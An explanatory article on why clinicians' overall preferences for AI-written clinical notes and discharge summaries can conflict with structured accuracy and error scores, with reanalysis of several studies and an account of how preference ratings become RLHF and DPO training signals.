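# Human preference ratings and expert quality scores: which to trust when they conflict in training and evaluating AI

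## Preference ratings and structured quality scores

People who compare two outputs of an AI system sometimes prefer the one that a more detailed assessment rates as worse. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians judged pairs of notes without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI-written note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%. However, they flagged hallucinations (content that the recorded visit did not support) in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians'.

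Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and automated note-takers, rely on human judgement because much of what these systems write has no single correct answer. A program can't check whether a summary is good the way it can check a sum. So people rate the outputs, and developers use the ratings to compare systems and train new ones.

A preference rating is an overall judgement of which output is better, or of how good a single output is, with no required criteria. A structured quality score is based on named criteria or a count of errors, under written rules. In medicine, for example, readers use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) to score a clinical note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine attributes. Five concern the content: accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, freedom from contradiction, and whether the note is current. Three concern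 the writing's organization, clarity and brevity, and the last is whether the author has drawn the facts together into an understanding of the patient. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* adds the nine scores to give a total between 9 and 45. In error annotation, the rater marks each error and labels its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

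An invented case shows how these can part. A doctor tells a patient with type 2 diabetes to take 500 mg of metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, twice a day instead of once. The patient mentions some nausea in the first week and a daily walk. An AI system writes:

> Follow-up, type 2 diabetes. Fasting glucose at home about 160 mg/dL. Mild nausea in first week of metformin, now gone. Walks 30 minutes daily. Plan: increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice daily; repeat blood tests in three months.

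The dose is double what the doctor ordered. A colleague's note on the same visit has the right dose but is only two lines long and leaves out the nausea and the walk.

In their preprint, Palm and colleagues report asking raters, "Which model note do you prefer?", with "I prefer both equally" as a third answer. A busy clinician could sensibly pick the AI note because it contains more information and is well organized. Nothing in it looks wrong, since 1,000 mg twice daily is an ordinary dose of metformin.

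The PDQI-9 requires the rater to score accuracy, which it defines as "The note is true. It is free of incorrect information." Suppose the rater plays the recording and gives the AI note 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, for a total of 42. The short note gets 5 for accuracy, 3 for thoroughness, 4 each for usefulness and organization, and 5 on the remaining items, for a total of 41. The structured total also ranks the note with the wrong dose higher, because every item counts the same. Error annotation can reverse the order. If a major error adds five penalty points and a minor error adds one, the AI note has 5 penalty points and the short note has 2, one for each omission (relevant content of the source that an output leaves out). A structured score therefore makes the rater consider accuracy, but the weights determine how much a low accuracy rating lowers the total.

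Scoring against written criteria still requires judgement. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, dropped the "useful" item from its scoring because the definition, that the note is "extremely relevant", was too ambiguous to apply.

### Who rates, how they rate, and what they can check

Ratings differ in who gives them, how they rate, and what they can check. Accounts of these conflicts tend to mix up these three variables by contrasting "human preference" with "expert assessment". The rater may be a crowd rater, whom a company recruits and pays and who has no professional training in the task, or an expert such as a physician or a translator. Either can make an overall choice or judge by named criteria. What they can check depends on whether they have the source and how much time they get.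 Expertise doesn't replace the source, so a professor of medicine without the transcript would probably miss the metformin error, which a crowd rater with the transcript could catch.

In the clinical-note study only the method of rating changed. The same clinicians gave the scores, the hallucination flags and the preferences, and they had the recording and the transcript at hand for all of them, so a story about lay people falling for fluent prose cannot explain the result. (Access to a recording does not guarantee that a rater plays it, and an overall choice is easy to make without doing so.)

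Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also varied the method, but used crowd raters for both versions. One group scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked the same outputs for ten types of error. The researchers estimated that refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the input lowered it much less. They attribute this to raters taking shortcuts and judging by what they can see at once. Raters can spot a refusal from the first line but have to look up a false statement. The error marks can also be wrong, since they came from crowd raters too, but the result suggests that the effort of checking affects overall ratings even when nobody has hidden the source.

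Preference ratings can also conflict with each other. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked human raters to score each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and to choose directly between two answers, with "equal" allowed. Across 500 pairs, the order implied by the separate scores disagreed with the direct choice 58% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict, because the researchers counted a disagreement whenever one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and two scores on a seven-point scale can easily tie. The inconsistent pairs were also those that raters saw as closer in quality. Still, part of the gap seems to come from what raters pay attention to. In some of the cases the researchers examined, raters gave denser answers higher marks in isolation but favoured accuracy when they saw two answers together. The metformin notes show why that might happen.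 Seeing 1,000 mg in one note and 500 mg in the other gives a reader a reason to open the recording that they wouldn't have after reading only one note.

### From ratings to rankings and training labels

In evaluation, researchers usually average the judgements into a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, often with each tie counted as half a win. By that rule, the AI notes in the study by Palm and colleagues have a win rate of 54%. Public rankings use the same principle at a larger scale. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by the results. Averaging reduces the effect of individual taste but not of habits that most raters share. If most readers overlook wrong doses, adding readers makes the win rate more precise without correcting for that oversight.

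In training, each comparison becomes a label. Of two answers to the same prompt, one counts as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", and from many such pairs developers train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a new output. It is usually a language model with an extra component that assigns a single number, the reward r, to any answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links rewards to choices:

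P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; if one answer's reward is 1 higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, and about 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

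Two properties of the formula matter when preference ratings conflict with expert scores. First, it uses only the gap between rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a high reward does not mean that an answer is correct. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Second, the formula does not include raters' reasons. If 73 of 100 raters pick the AI's metformin note for its detail, the best-fitting gap is about 1 in its favour, and the labels contain nothing about the dose. Even the strength of a preference may be lost. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which raters answered on an eight-point scale and the researchers reduced each answer to a binary choice before training.

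In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons of its answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that, at the best solution to the penalised problem, the reward of an answer is β log(π/πref), plus a constant that cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula is used to compare two answers to the same prompt. Here π and πref are the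 probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can therefore train directly on the comparisons by raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Direct preference optimisation is simpler to run, but it learns from the same choices, including the mistakes, and with either method training can amplify a slight bias in the ratings. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that now includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Training still relies on human preferences for qualities that are hard to specify, especially style.

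The form of the rating can also affect which trained system appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on direct choices and another on separate scores, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several candidate answers. When people evaluated the results by direct choice, the system built on choices gained 11.2 percentage points over the model that generated the answers, used without selection, and the system built on scores gained 5.3. When people evaluated by separate scores, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively, a small difference that no longer favored the system built on choices.

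### What a rater's judgement is for

Lambert contrasts asking a rater which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. The second question has a right answer, but the first probably doesn't. Interpreting a conflict between a rater's judgement and expert scores therefore depends on which kind of question the rater was answering. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to sort these questions by distinguishing three roles that a rater's judgement can play.

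In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. If the designers disagree with a rater, they can overrule the rater. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, the model with which OpenAI established the standard RLHF recipe in 2022. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected raters partly for agreement with their own labels.

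A judgement can instead serve as evidence about something that does not depend on the designers. If that is a plain fact, such as whether a statement is true, the raters need to know the field or the case. If it is a fact about a community, such as what its members find offensive, the raters need to resemble or understand that community. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work here because the researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

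Finally, raters can have authority to decide, like a small legislature. The designers then have reason to follow the result because of who the raters are, whether or not it matches some independent truth. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers consent to be bound by the result. One question Coyne considers suitable is whether a chatbot should take a stance on a politically controversial matter or decline to answer.

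On the evidence reading, a rating is like a measurement. If a preference for the AI's metformin note counts as evidence that the note is faithful to the visit, and an expert score marks it as unfaithful, at least one of them is wrong, and the question is which rater was better placed to know. Coyne treats the correctness of a medication dose as this kind of question, and here the recording determines the answer, regardless of how many raters disagree. Experts can also be wrong. An expert without the recording can miss an error in the dose, and one with a poor rulebook can penalise a trivial fault. Neither rating is wrong if the preference is taken as evidence of what clinicians like to read, because it measures that directly and the accuracy score measures something else.

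When raters have the authority to decide a question, a conflicting expert score does not show that they chose wrongly. Suppose a hospital asks a representative panel of patients to decide which kind of appointment letter it sends. The panel chooses long, friendly letters over terse ones, and medical editors then give the long letters lower marks for concision. The editors may have described the letters correctly, but at most they have given the panel a reason to reconsider.

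Few rating exercises can claim this protection. Crowd workers hired for their availability are not a representative sample, and a company that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff has not consented to be bound by them. Coyne calls that mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Even raters with authority over the style of a note would have none over what the doctor prescribed. On the extension reading, the test is whether the designers would side with the expert score once they saw it. If they want accurate notes, Coyne's argument implies that they should pick raters for their ability to judge accuracy, and which score to trust again depends on evidence.

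Coyne proposes rating each quality separately and choosing the raters, the wording and the way of combining answers for each. For a clinical note, experts with the recording could rate the accuracy of the dose, and the people who will use the note could rate its layout. Someone must still decide how much weight to give good layout against a wrong dose. Coyne acknowledges this problem and leaves it open, but points out that a single overall score also contains such a weighting.

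Most rating tasks do not state the rater's role. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or the standards of the community. Asking clinicians only which note they prefer is even less specific. One clinician may choose the note that seems truest and another the note that would need the least editing before signing, and a win rate combines their answers.

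## AI scribe notes that clinicians preferred despite more hallucinations

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and correct before signing. Palm and colleagues tested one such product, Suki. They screened 930 visits from the company's October 2024 records and kept recordings in English that lasted at least a minute, were clear enough to transcribe and contained nothing that could identify the patient. This left 126 visits, and they used 97: 20 each from general medicine, pediatrics, orthopedics and cardiology, and 17 from obstetrics and gynecology.

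Suki's language model wrote a note on each visit from the transcript and some basic information about the patient and clinician. A physician wrote a second note from the same material and the recording. One physician in each specialty wrote all of its human notes, and none of the five had taken part in the visits. In their preprint, Palm and colleagues say that a treating doctor who was asked for an ideal note and had no time pressure would probably have written a considerably better one.

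Two reviewers in each specialty read both notes on every visit in their field, for a total of 194 comparisons. The notes were labelled only "Model 1" and "Model 2". Each reviewer scored both notes on ten items, ticked a box if any inaccuracies came from hallucinated content, and chose the note they preferred. Eight items come from the PDQI-9. The researchers dropped its question about whether a note is up to date, which they thought did not apply to a scribe, and added two items on whether the note suits the specialty and whether it is free of prejudice.

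| Item | What the reviewer judges | Physician notes | AI notes | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The note is true and has no incorrect information | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Thorough | It covers all the issues that matter to the patient | 3.80 | 4.22 | +0.43 | <0.001 |
| Useful | It is relevant and gives valuable information or analysis | 4.03 | 4.05 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
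| Organized | Its structure helps the reader follow the patient's course | 4.01 | 4.19 | +0.18 | 0.03 |
| Comprehensible | It is clear and unambiguous | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.06 | 0.38 |
| Succinct | It is brief and does not repeat itself | 4.40 | 3.72 | −0.67 | <0.001 |
| Synthesized | It reflects an understanding of the patient and an ability to plan care | 4.22 | 4.09 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Internally consistent | No part ignores or contradicts another | 4.47 | 4.31 | −0.16 | 0.004 |
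| Appropriate for specialty | Its language and content are typical of the specialty | 4.38 | 4.29 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Fair | It shows no prejudice about the patient's identity | 4.82 | 4.83 | +0.01 | 0.70 |
| **Average of the ten items** | | 4.25 | 4.20 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hallucination | Any inaccuracy comes from hallucinated content (yes or no) | 20% | 31% | +11 points | 0.01 |
| Preferred overall | | 39% | 47% | | |

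Accuracy is the only one of the ten items that directly concerns whether the note is true. A reviewer who does not check every detail can rate a note as more thorough because of a detail it invented. No item measures how much harm an error could do, and neither does the hallucination box, which a reviewer ticks once whether the note invents a drug allergy or a harmless remark about the weather.

### What the published tables support

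Palm and colleagues point out that the overall preference and the average score favour different notes. The calculations below are a reanalysis of their published tables and do not appear in the paper.

The physicians' lead in the average score is small and depends on one item, succinctness. Physician notes score higher on five items and AI notes on the other five, and succinctness accounts for more than half of the physicians' combined lead on their five. Without it, the AI notes average 4.25 and the physician notes 4.23. Removing only thoroughness, the AI notes' best item, widens the physicians' lead to 4.29 against 4.19. With both items removed, the physicians lead by 0.03. The average therefore mostly reflects how much a longer, more complete note gains for completeness and loses for length.

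The average also leaves out the hallucination flag. If the flag were an eleventh item, worth 5 points for a note with no hallucination and 1 for a note with any, the physician notes would lead by about 0.09 instead of 0.05. They would stay ahead even without the succinctness item. Nobody has shown that this weighting is right, but equal weighting of the ten items has no better justification.

The evidence that the AI notes contained more hallucinations is much better than the evidence that clinicians in general preferred them. Reviewers preferred the AI note 89 times and the physician note 74 times. The journal's table lists another 26 (14%) under "Difference", although the difference between 89 and 74 is 15. The preprint by Palm and colleagues labels the same column "Both", so these are the ties. That makes 189 answers, five short of the 194 comparisons. A sign test excludes the ties, so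 its p-value is the chance that a fair coin tossed 163 times would split at least as unevenly as 89 to 74. That p-value is about 0.27 (0.24 by the usual approximation), so chance could easily explain the split. The difference in hallucinations has a p-value of 0.01.

The overall count also hides a sharp division between specialties. The percentages for each reviewer convert to these counts:

| Specialty | Preferred AI note | Preferred physician note |
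|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 24 | 10 |
| Orthopedics | 22 | 8 |
| General medicine | 21 | 8 |
| Pediatrics | 16 | 22 |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 6 | 26 |

Outside obstetrics and gynecology, reviewers chose the AI note 83 times and the physician's note 48 times (sign test, p ≈ 0.003). But excluding the specialty with the most contrary result will always make the rest look more united. Excluding cardiology instead gives 65 to 64. The test also assumes the choices are independent, but they all came from ten reviewers reading the work of five physicians. Six reviewers chose the AI note more often and four chose the physician's, which is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

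Within specialties, the conflict between scores and preferences mostly disappears. Palm and colleagues report that reviewers in obstetrics and gynecology and in pediatrics tended to score the physician notes higher on individual items, while those in the other three fields tended to score the AI notes higher. Preferences followed the same pattern. The overall results can still conflict because an average reflects the size of each note's lead, while a vote records only which note was preferred. According to the preprint, the physician who wrote the obstetric notes averaged 4.75 out of 5, whereas the other four averaged about 4.14 between them. If the obstetrician's lead over the AI was more than about 0.3 points, the AI notes must have scored higher in the other four specialties combined. One high-scoring physician could therefore have raised the physicians' overall average above the AI's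 while adding only 26 votes for the physician notes.

The published tables give totals and don't match each reviewer's preference with the hallucinations that reviewer flagged in the same two notes. About 134 of the 194 reviews of AI notes reported no hallucination, and reviewers preferred the AI note in only 89 comparisons. It is therefore possible, though unlikely, that no reviewer preferred an AI note in which they had found a hallucination. The figures don't prove that anyone knowingly chose a note with a hallucination over one without. The raw data, which the researchers offer to share, could settle this.

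### Why a clinician might prefer the AI note

The reviewers may have cared more about completeness and structure than about brevity. The AI notes had their largest leads on thoroughness and organization, and they average higher once succinctness is excluded. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found a similar pattern in an outpatient clinic, where it compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes on the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes gained most on organization (4.67 against 3.89) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94), but were slightly behind on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). As in the metformin example, the structured total was higher for the less accurate notes.

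The reviewers may also have seen the notes as drafts with errors that were easy to fix. Deleting a sentence about a symptom the patient never mentioned takes a few seconds, if the doctor notices it, whereas adding something the note left out means remembering it or going back to the recording. On this view, it is reasonable to prefer a complete draft with an occasional false statement to an accurate but sparse one. However, the reviewers did not have to edit or sign anything. The researchers did not ask them to explain their choices, but call for interviews or similar work on how physicians balance thoroughness against succinctness. The explanation also holds only if doctors correct their drafts.

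A third possible explanation is the quality of the human notes. Each specialty had only one physician author, so a reviewer's preference may reflect that person's writing as much as anything about AI. With this design, we can't tell whether obstetricians want something the scribe did not provide or whether one obstetrician writes unusually good notes. Similarly, a mediocre human author could have made the AI look good in cardiology.

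The blinding may also have been imperfect. A figure caption labels the AI notes Model 1 and the physician notes Model 2. If those labels stayed the same throughout, a reviewer who read 20 pairs could have formed an opinion of "Model 1" early and applied it to later pairs.

Palm and four co-authors all list Suki AI among their affiliations, which gives them an interest in a good result for the scribe. They nevertheless reported its higher hallucination rate. They also called their notes, from October 2024, somewhat outdated, so the rates may not apply to current scribes. The conflict could still arise with a newer product if it writes fuller notes than a physician and sometimes makes mistakes.

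The accuracy scores and hallucination flags deserve more trust than the preferences on whether the notes were faithful to the visits, because they measure this directly and the reviewers could check the notes against the recordings. The ten-item average doesn't deserve the same trust because, like a preference, it balances accuracy against length and layout, though with fixed weights that nobody chose with patient safety in mind. The preferences are useful evidence of which draft these reviewers liked better, as long as they are read separately for each specialty.

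### The Veterans Health Administration comparison

A larger test of scribes from several vendors gave a more one-sided result. A team led by Ashok Reddy at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, published the comparison in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on a modified PDQI-9 without knowing which were written by AI, and the human notes scored higher in every case.

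The gap between human and AI scores varied widely across the five visits. In a visit for acute low back pain with background noise, human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives 42.2 against 34.8 for a chest pain visit in which doctor and patient wore masks, and 38.4 against 32.8 for a nurse's appointment with a heart failure patient. In the other two visits, both with accented speech, the difference was not statistically significant.

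On average, the AI notes scored lower on all ten items. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the largest deficits were in thoroughness, organization and usefulness. In the Suki study, the AI notes had scored higher on thoroughness and organization. The veterans' study also included freedom from hallucination among its ten items, so an invented statement directly lowered the total score.

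Sound quality probably accounts for part of the contrast. The Suki researchers excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, while the researchers in the veterans' study added noise and masks on purpose. A scribe that misses half of a conversation won't write a thorough or well-organized note. But the heart failure visit had no noise, masks or accented speech, and the AI notes still trailed by 5.6 points. That is 0.56 points per item across ten items, about eleven times the gap in the Suki study.

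The studies also differed in that one evaluated a single product made by the researchers' own company, while the veterans' study averaged 11 products, some of which may have been poor. Federal Practitioner quotes the veterans' researchers as saying that contractual limits prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors. Their average is of limited use to a hospital that wants to know about one product. But several people wrote the human notes in their study, so it is less likely that one gifted or careless writer decided the result.

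Other simulated visits have produced the opposite ranking. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human* used exam cases from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, with professional actors as patients and three general practitioners as blinded raters. The AI notes scored as well as the human notes or better on a modified PDQI-9, though the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.071). Structured scores therefore do not always favour human notes, and the veterans' result does not show that clinicians' preferences generally need correcting.

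The veterans' study shows the value of testing scribes independently under difficult conditions. A clinic that tried a scribe only in quiet rooms might like its notes and never discover how much worse they get in a noisy room. Researchers can detect this before anyone uses the scribe with a patient by giving structured scores to notes from staged visits, where they know exactly what was said.

### What happens to the draft

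All of these ratings are of unedited notes. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University who was not involved in the veterans' study, told Federal Practitioner that researchers had yet to examine "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart." An error that the doctor removes doesn't harm the patient, so the case for preferring a fuller but less accurate draft depends on how carefully doctors check it.

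*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians reviewed 356 of the drafts for four kinds of error and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected).

| Type of error | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
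|---|---|---|
| Omission: the physician would have included it | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: nobody discussed it in the visit | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: real information that the scribe misreported or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: content that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Most of the errors were mild or moderate, which gives some support to the idea that doctors see them as easy to fix. For example, one note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and the physician rated the error 2 for severity. But 19 notes, or 5.3%, contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. These included a false statement that the patient had diabetes, a wrong medication dose in the plan and an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were about twice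 as likely to be serious, with 22% rated 4 or 5 compared with 11% of omissions. A count of hallucinations without severity ratings is therefore incomplete, because most are mild or moderate but some are too serious to treat as minor edits.

The Davis physicians found hallucinations in a much smaller share of notes than the 31% in the Suki study, but this doesn't show that their scribe was better. They reviewed drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and didn't have to check a transcript. The Suki reviewers had recordings but no memory of the visits. The Davis survey also counted misattributed facts separately from invented ones. The Davis physicians had volunteered as early users, who may be more forgiving of a new tool or more alert to its faults.

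The pilot turned its ratings into a quality score with a weakness similar to that of the PDQI-9 average. Each of the four error types is worth one point, less 0.2 for every step of severity, so a perfect note scores 4. A note with one hallucination at the highest severity scores 3.0, while a note with an omission, a hallucination and an accidental inclusion, all rated 2, scores 2.8. The formula therefore ranks the note that could cause imminent harm above the one with three lesser faults. The median score of 4.0 that Taylor reports accurately describes the typical note, but a hospital concerned with safety would learn more from the 19 serious cases.

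The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for a separate set of 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the reviewed ones, about eight of the 143 would have kept an error that could seriously harm the patient. The real number could be lower, because physicians may have read those notes and found nothing to correct. It could also be higher if the physicians who edited least also checked least. The pilot did not link the errors to the edits, so we cannot tell which is the case.

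Editing is also a poor measure of accuracy because physicians may change a note for reasons other than errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 of their reviewed drafts a perfect score for safety, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. They presumably rewrote for style or to suit the habits of their specialty. Across individual physicians, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Light editing may mean that the note was good, or that the physician was lenient or rushed.

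Vendors nevertheless use this kind of information to monitor their products. Abridge, another scribe company, says it tracks "clinician edits, star ratings and free-text feedback" and tests new versions head to head against old ones, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). Vendors can learn from edits and ratings that a note annoys its users, as with the psychotherapist in the same article who complained that the scribe missed patients' emotional tone, but an error that the user overlooks produces no edit or complaint for them to learn from.

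Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. He also pointed out that a scribe can only document what someone says aloud, so it will miss a physical finding that the doctor notices but doesn't mention. A reviewer with the recording would miss it too. The Davis physicians were better placed than the Suki reviewers here, because they had been in the room and could know that the finding belonged in the note.

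### How errors and length affect later summaries

A signed note is used by whoever treats the patient next, and increasingly by other AI systems that summarize the record. The extra detail that made the AI notes seem thorough may then burden later readers. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports a study in which physicians who used scribes spent modestly less time on documentation but produced longer notes. Often a colleague has to read the longer note, and a preference rating from the doctor who saved time doesn't measure that burden.

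Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how adding AI-written text to patient records affects later AI summaries. They used the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a critical care database that predates AI-written notes. A language model first summarized each patient's stay from all the notes written before discharge. The researchers then inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes, which made up 5% to 50% of the resulting record, and had the same model summarize the stay again. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of either text copied from earlier human notes or standard boilerplate.

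The AI insertions did more damage than the other text. A language model acting as judge scored the reader's summaries for accuracy on a five-point scale. When insertions filled half of the record, the scores were 0.47 points lower with AI insertions than with copied snippets, and 0.43 points lower than with boilerplate. All the insertions were equally long, so length could not explain the gap. To test whether AI phrasing was responsible, the researchers had a model reword the copied human notes without changing their content. This barely affected the scores, so the harm came from what the AI summaries contained.

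The effect was modest, at about half the variation between repeated runs of the same reader on the same record, but word overlap with the clinician's own summary fell for all seven readers. Their summaries became longer and contained more claims missing from the clinician's version, while the share of claims that contradicted it barely changed. Some of the added claims may have been true details that the clinician thought unimportant. If so, measured accuracy fell partly because the readers were less selective, which is similar to the problem behind the Suki notes' low succinctness score.

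In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite a passage of a patient's record to plant a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as a possibility that doctors had not yet ruled out. The main reader included the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it does not, a difference that could be due to chance. The other readers' rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records passed on the most planted diagnoses. Nearly all the summaries kept the cautious wording.

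These were artificial insertions into hospital records, so the rates do not apply directly to scribe notes from a clinic, but they show one way an error that a busy doctor leaves in a draft could outlast the visit. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. The researchers had chosen half of the 24 cases from those where the diagnosis reached the summary, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens. The summaries' overall quality scores hardly changed when they included a planted diagnosis.

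## Hospital summaries with more errors and equal preference

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that tells the family doctor or nursing home what happened during the stay and what should happen next. The narrative part takes time because the doctor has to condense days of notes by many people. A program that drafts these summaries has to select what matters from the whole record, while an AI scribe only has to work from one conversation.

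*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician narratives for 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote each AI narrative from the notes that preceded the discharge. The physician narratives came from the patients' records, so they were finished documents, while the AI narratives were uncorrected first drafts.

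Twenty-two physicians read the narratives without knowing who had written them. Fourteen were hospitalists, who treat patients in hospital and write these summaries. The other eight worked in primary care or skilled nursing facilities, where doctors receive the summaries. For each pair, two hospitalists checked both narratives against the notes for errors, and a researcher merged their lists. The same two hospitalists and two of the receiving doctors also rated both narratives and said which they preferred.

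| Measure | AI | Physician | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 | <0.001 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| **All errors per summary** | 2.91 | 1.82 | <0.001 |
| Potential harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| Potential harm per summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 | <0.001 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 | <0.001 |
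| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 | <0.001 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 | 0.02 |
| **Overall quality (1–5)** | 3.67 | 3.77 | 0.21 |

Omissions account for 0.89 of the 1.09 extra errors in the average AI summary. The AI summaries had slightly fewer hallucinations than the physicians' summaries. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may not have been mistakes, since a doctor writing on the day of discharge can know things that no earlier note recorded. The researchers raise this possibility but can't rule out that the doctors misremembered.

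Williams and colleagues report that reviewers preferred the AI and physician summaries equally, citing a chi-square test (5.2, p = 0.27). That statistic gives that p-value only with four degrees of freedom, as in a table of three kinds of reviewer by three answers (AI, physician or no preference). If that was the table, the test found no clear difference in preference between hospitalists, primary care doctors and nursing-facility doctors, but did not test whether reviewers as a whole had a favourite. The overall quality scores are better evidence of a tie, because they differ by only 0.1 on a five-point scale.

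### Harm per error and harm per summary

The hospitalists rated the potential harm of each error, and of each summary as a whole, on a scale adapted from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A score of 1 means possible distress or inconvenience, and 4 means possible permanent harm. The average AI error was no more harmful than the average physician error, but the average AI summary scored more than twice as high for harm as the average physician summary.

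The two results are compatible because harm per error doesn't measure how many errors there are. If a summary's only error is leaving out an urgent follow-up scan, and a reviewer rates that omission 4, its harm per error is 4. Adding three harmless wrong dates, each rated 0, lowers harm per error to 1, even though it makes the summary worse.

Multiplying the average harm per error by the number of errors gives a total of about 3.9 points for an AI summary and 2.4 for a physician's. These totals are only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that four errors rated 1 are as bad as one rated 4. The reviewers judged each summary as a whole rather than adding up points. Their overall scores were far below these totals, perhaps partly because each reviewer had found only some of the errors on the merged list.

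A hospital that judged by harm per error would conclude that the AI was as safe as its physicians, while one that judged by harm per summary would prefer the physicians. Harm per summary is the better measure for deciding which document to send, because the next doctor acts on the whole document. Harm per error measures only whether the AI's mistakes are more harmful on average than the physicians' mistakes, and in this case they were not.

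The researchers argue that the gap of about half a point may have little clinical significance, since both averages are below 1 and clinicians interpret the scale differently. That is a fair reading of the typical summary, but an average below 1 can include a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. In San Francisco, Williams and colleagues found six AI errors and five physician errors that scored 4 or more. Ten of those eleven were omissions, so a safety check designed around hallucinations would have missed nearly all of them. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, however, hallucinations in scribe notes were more often serious than omissions.

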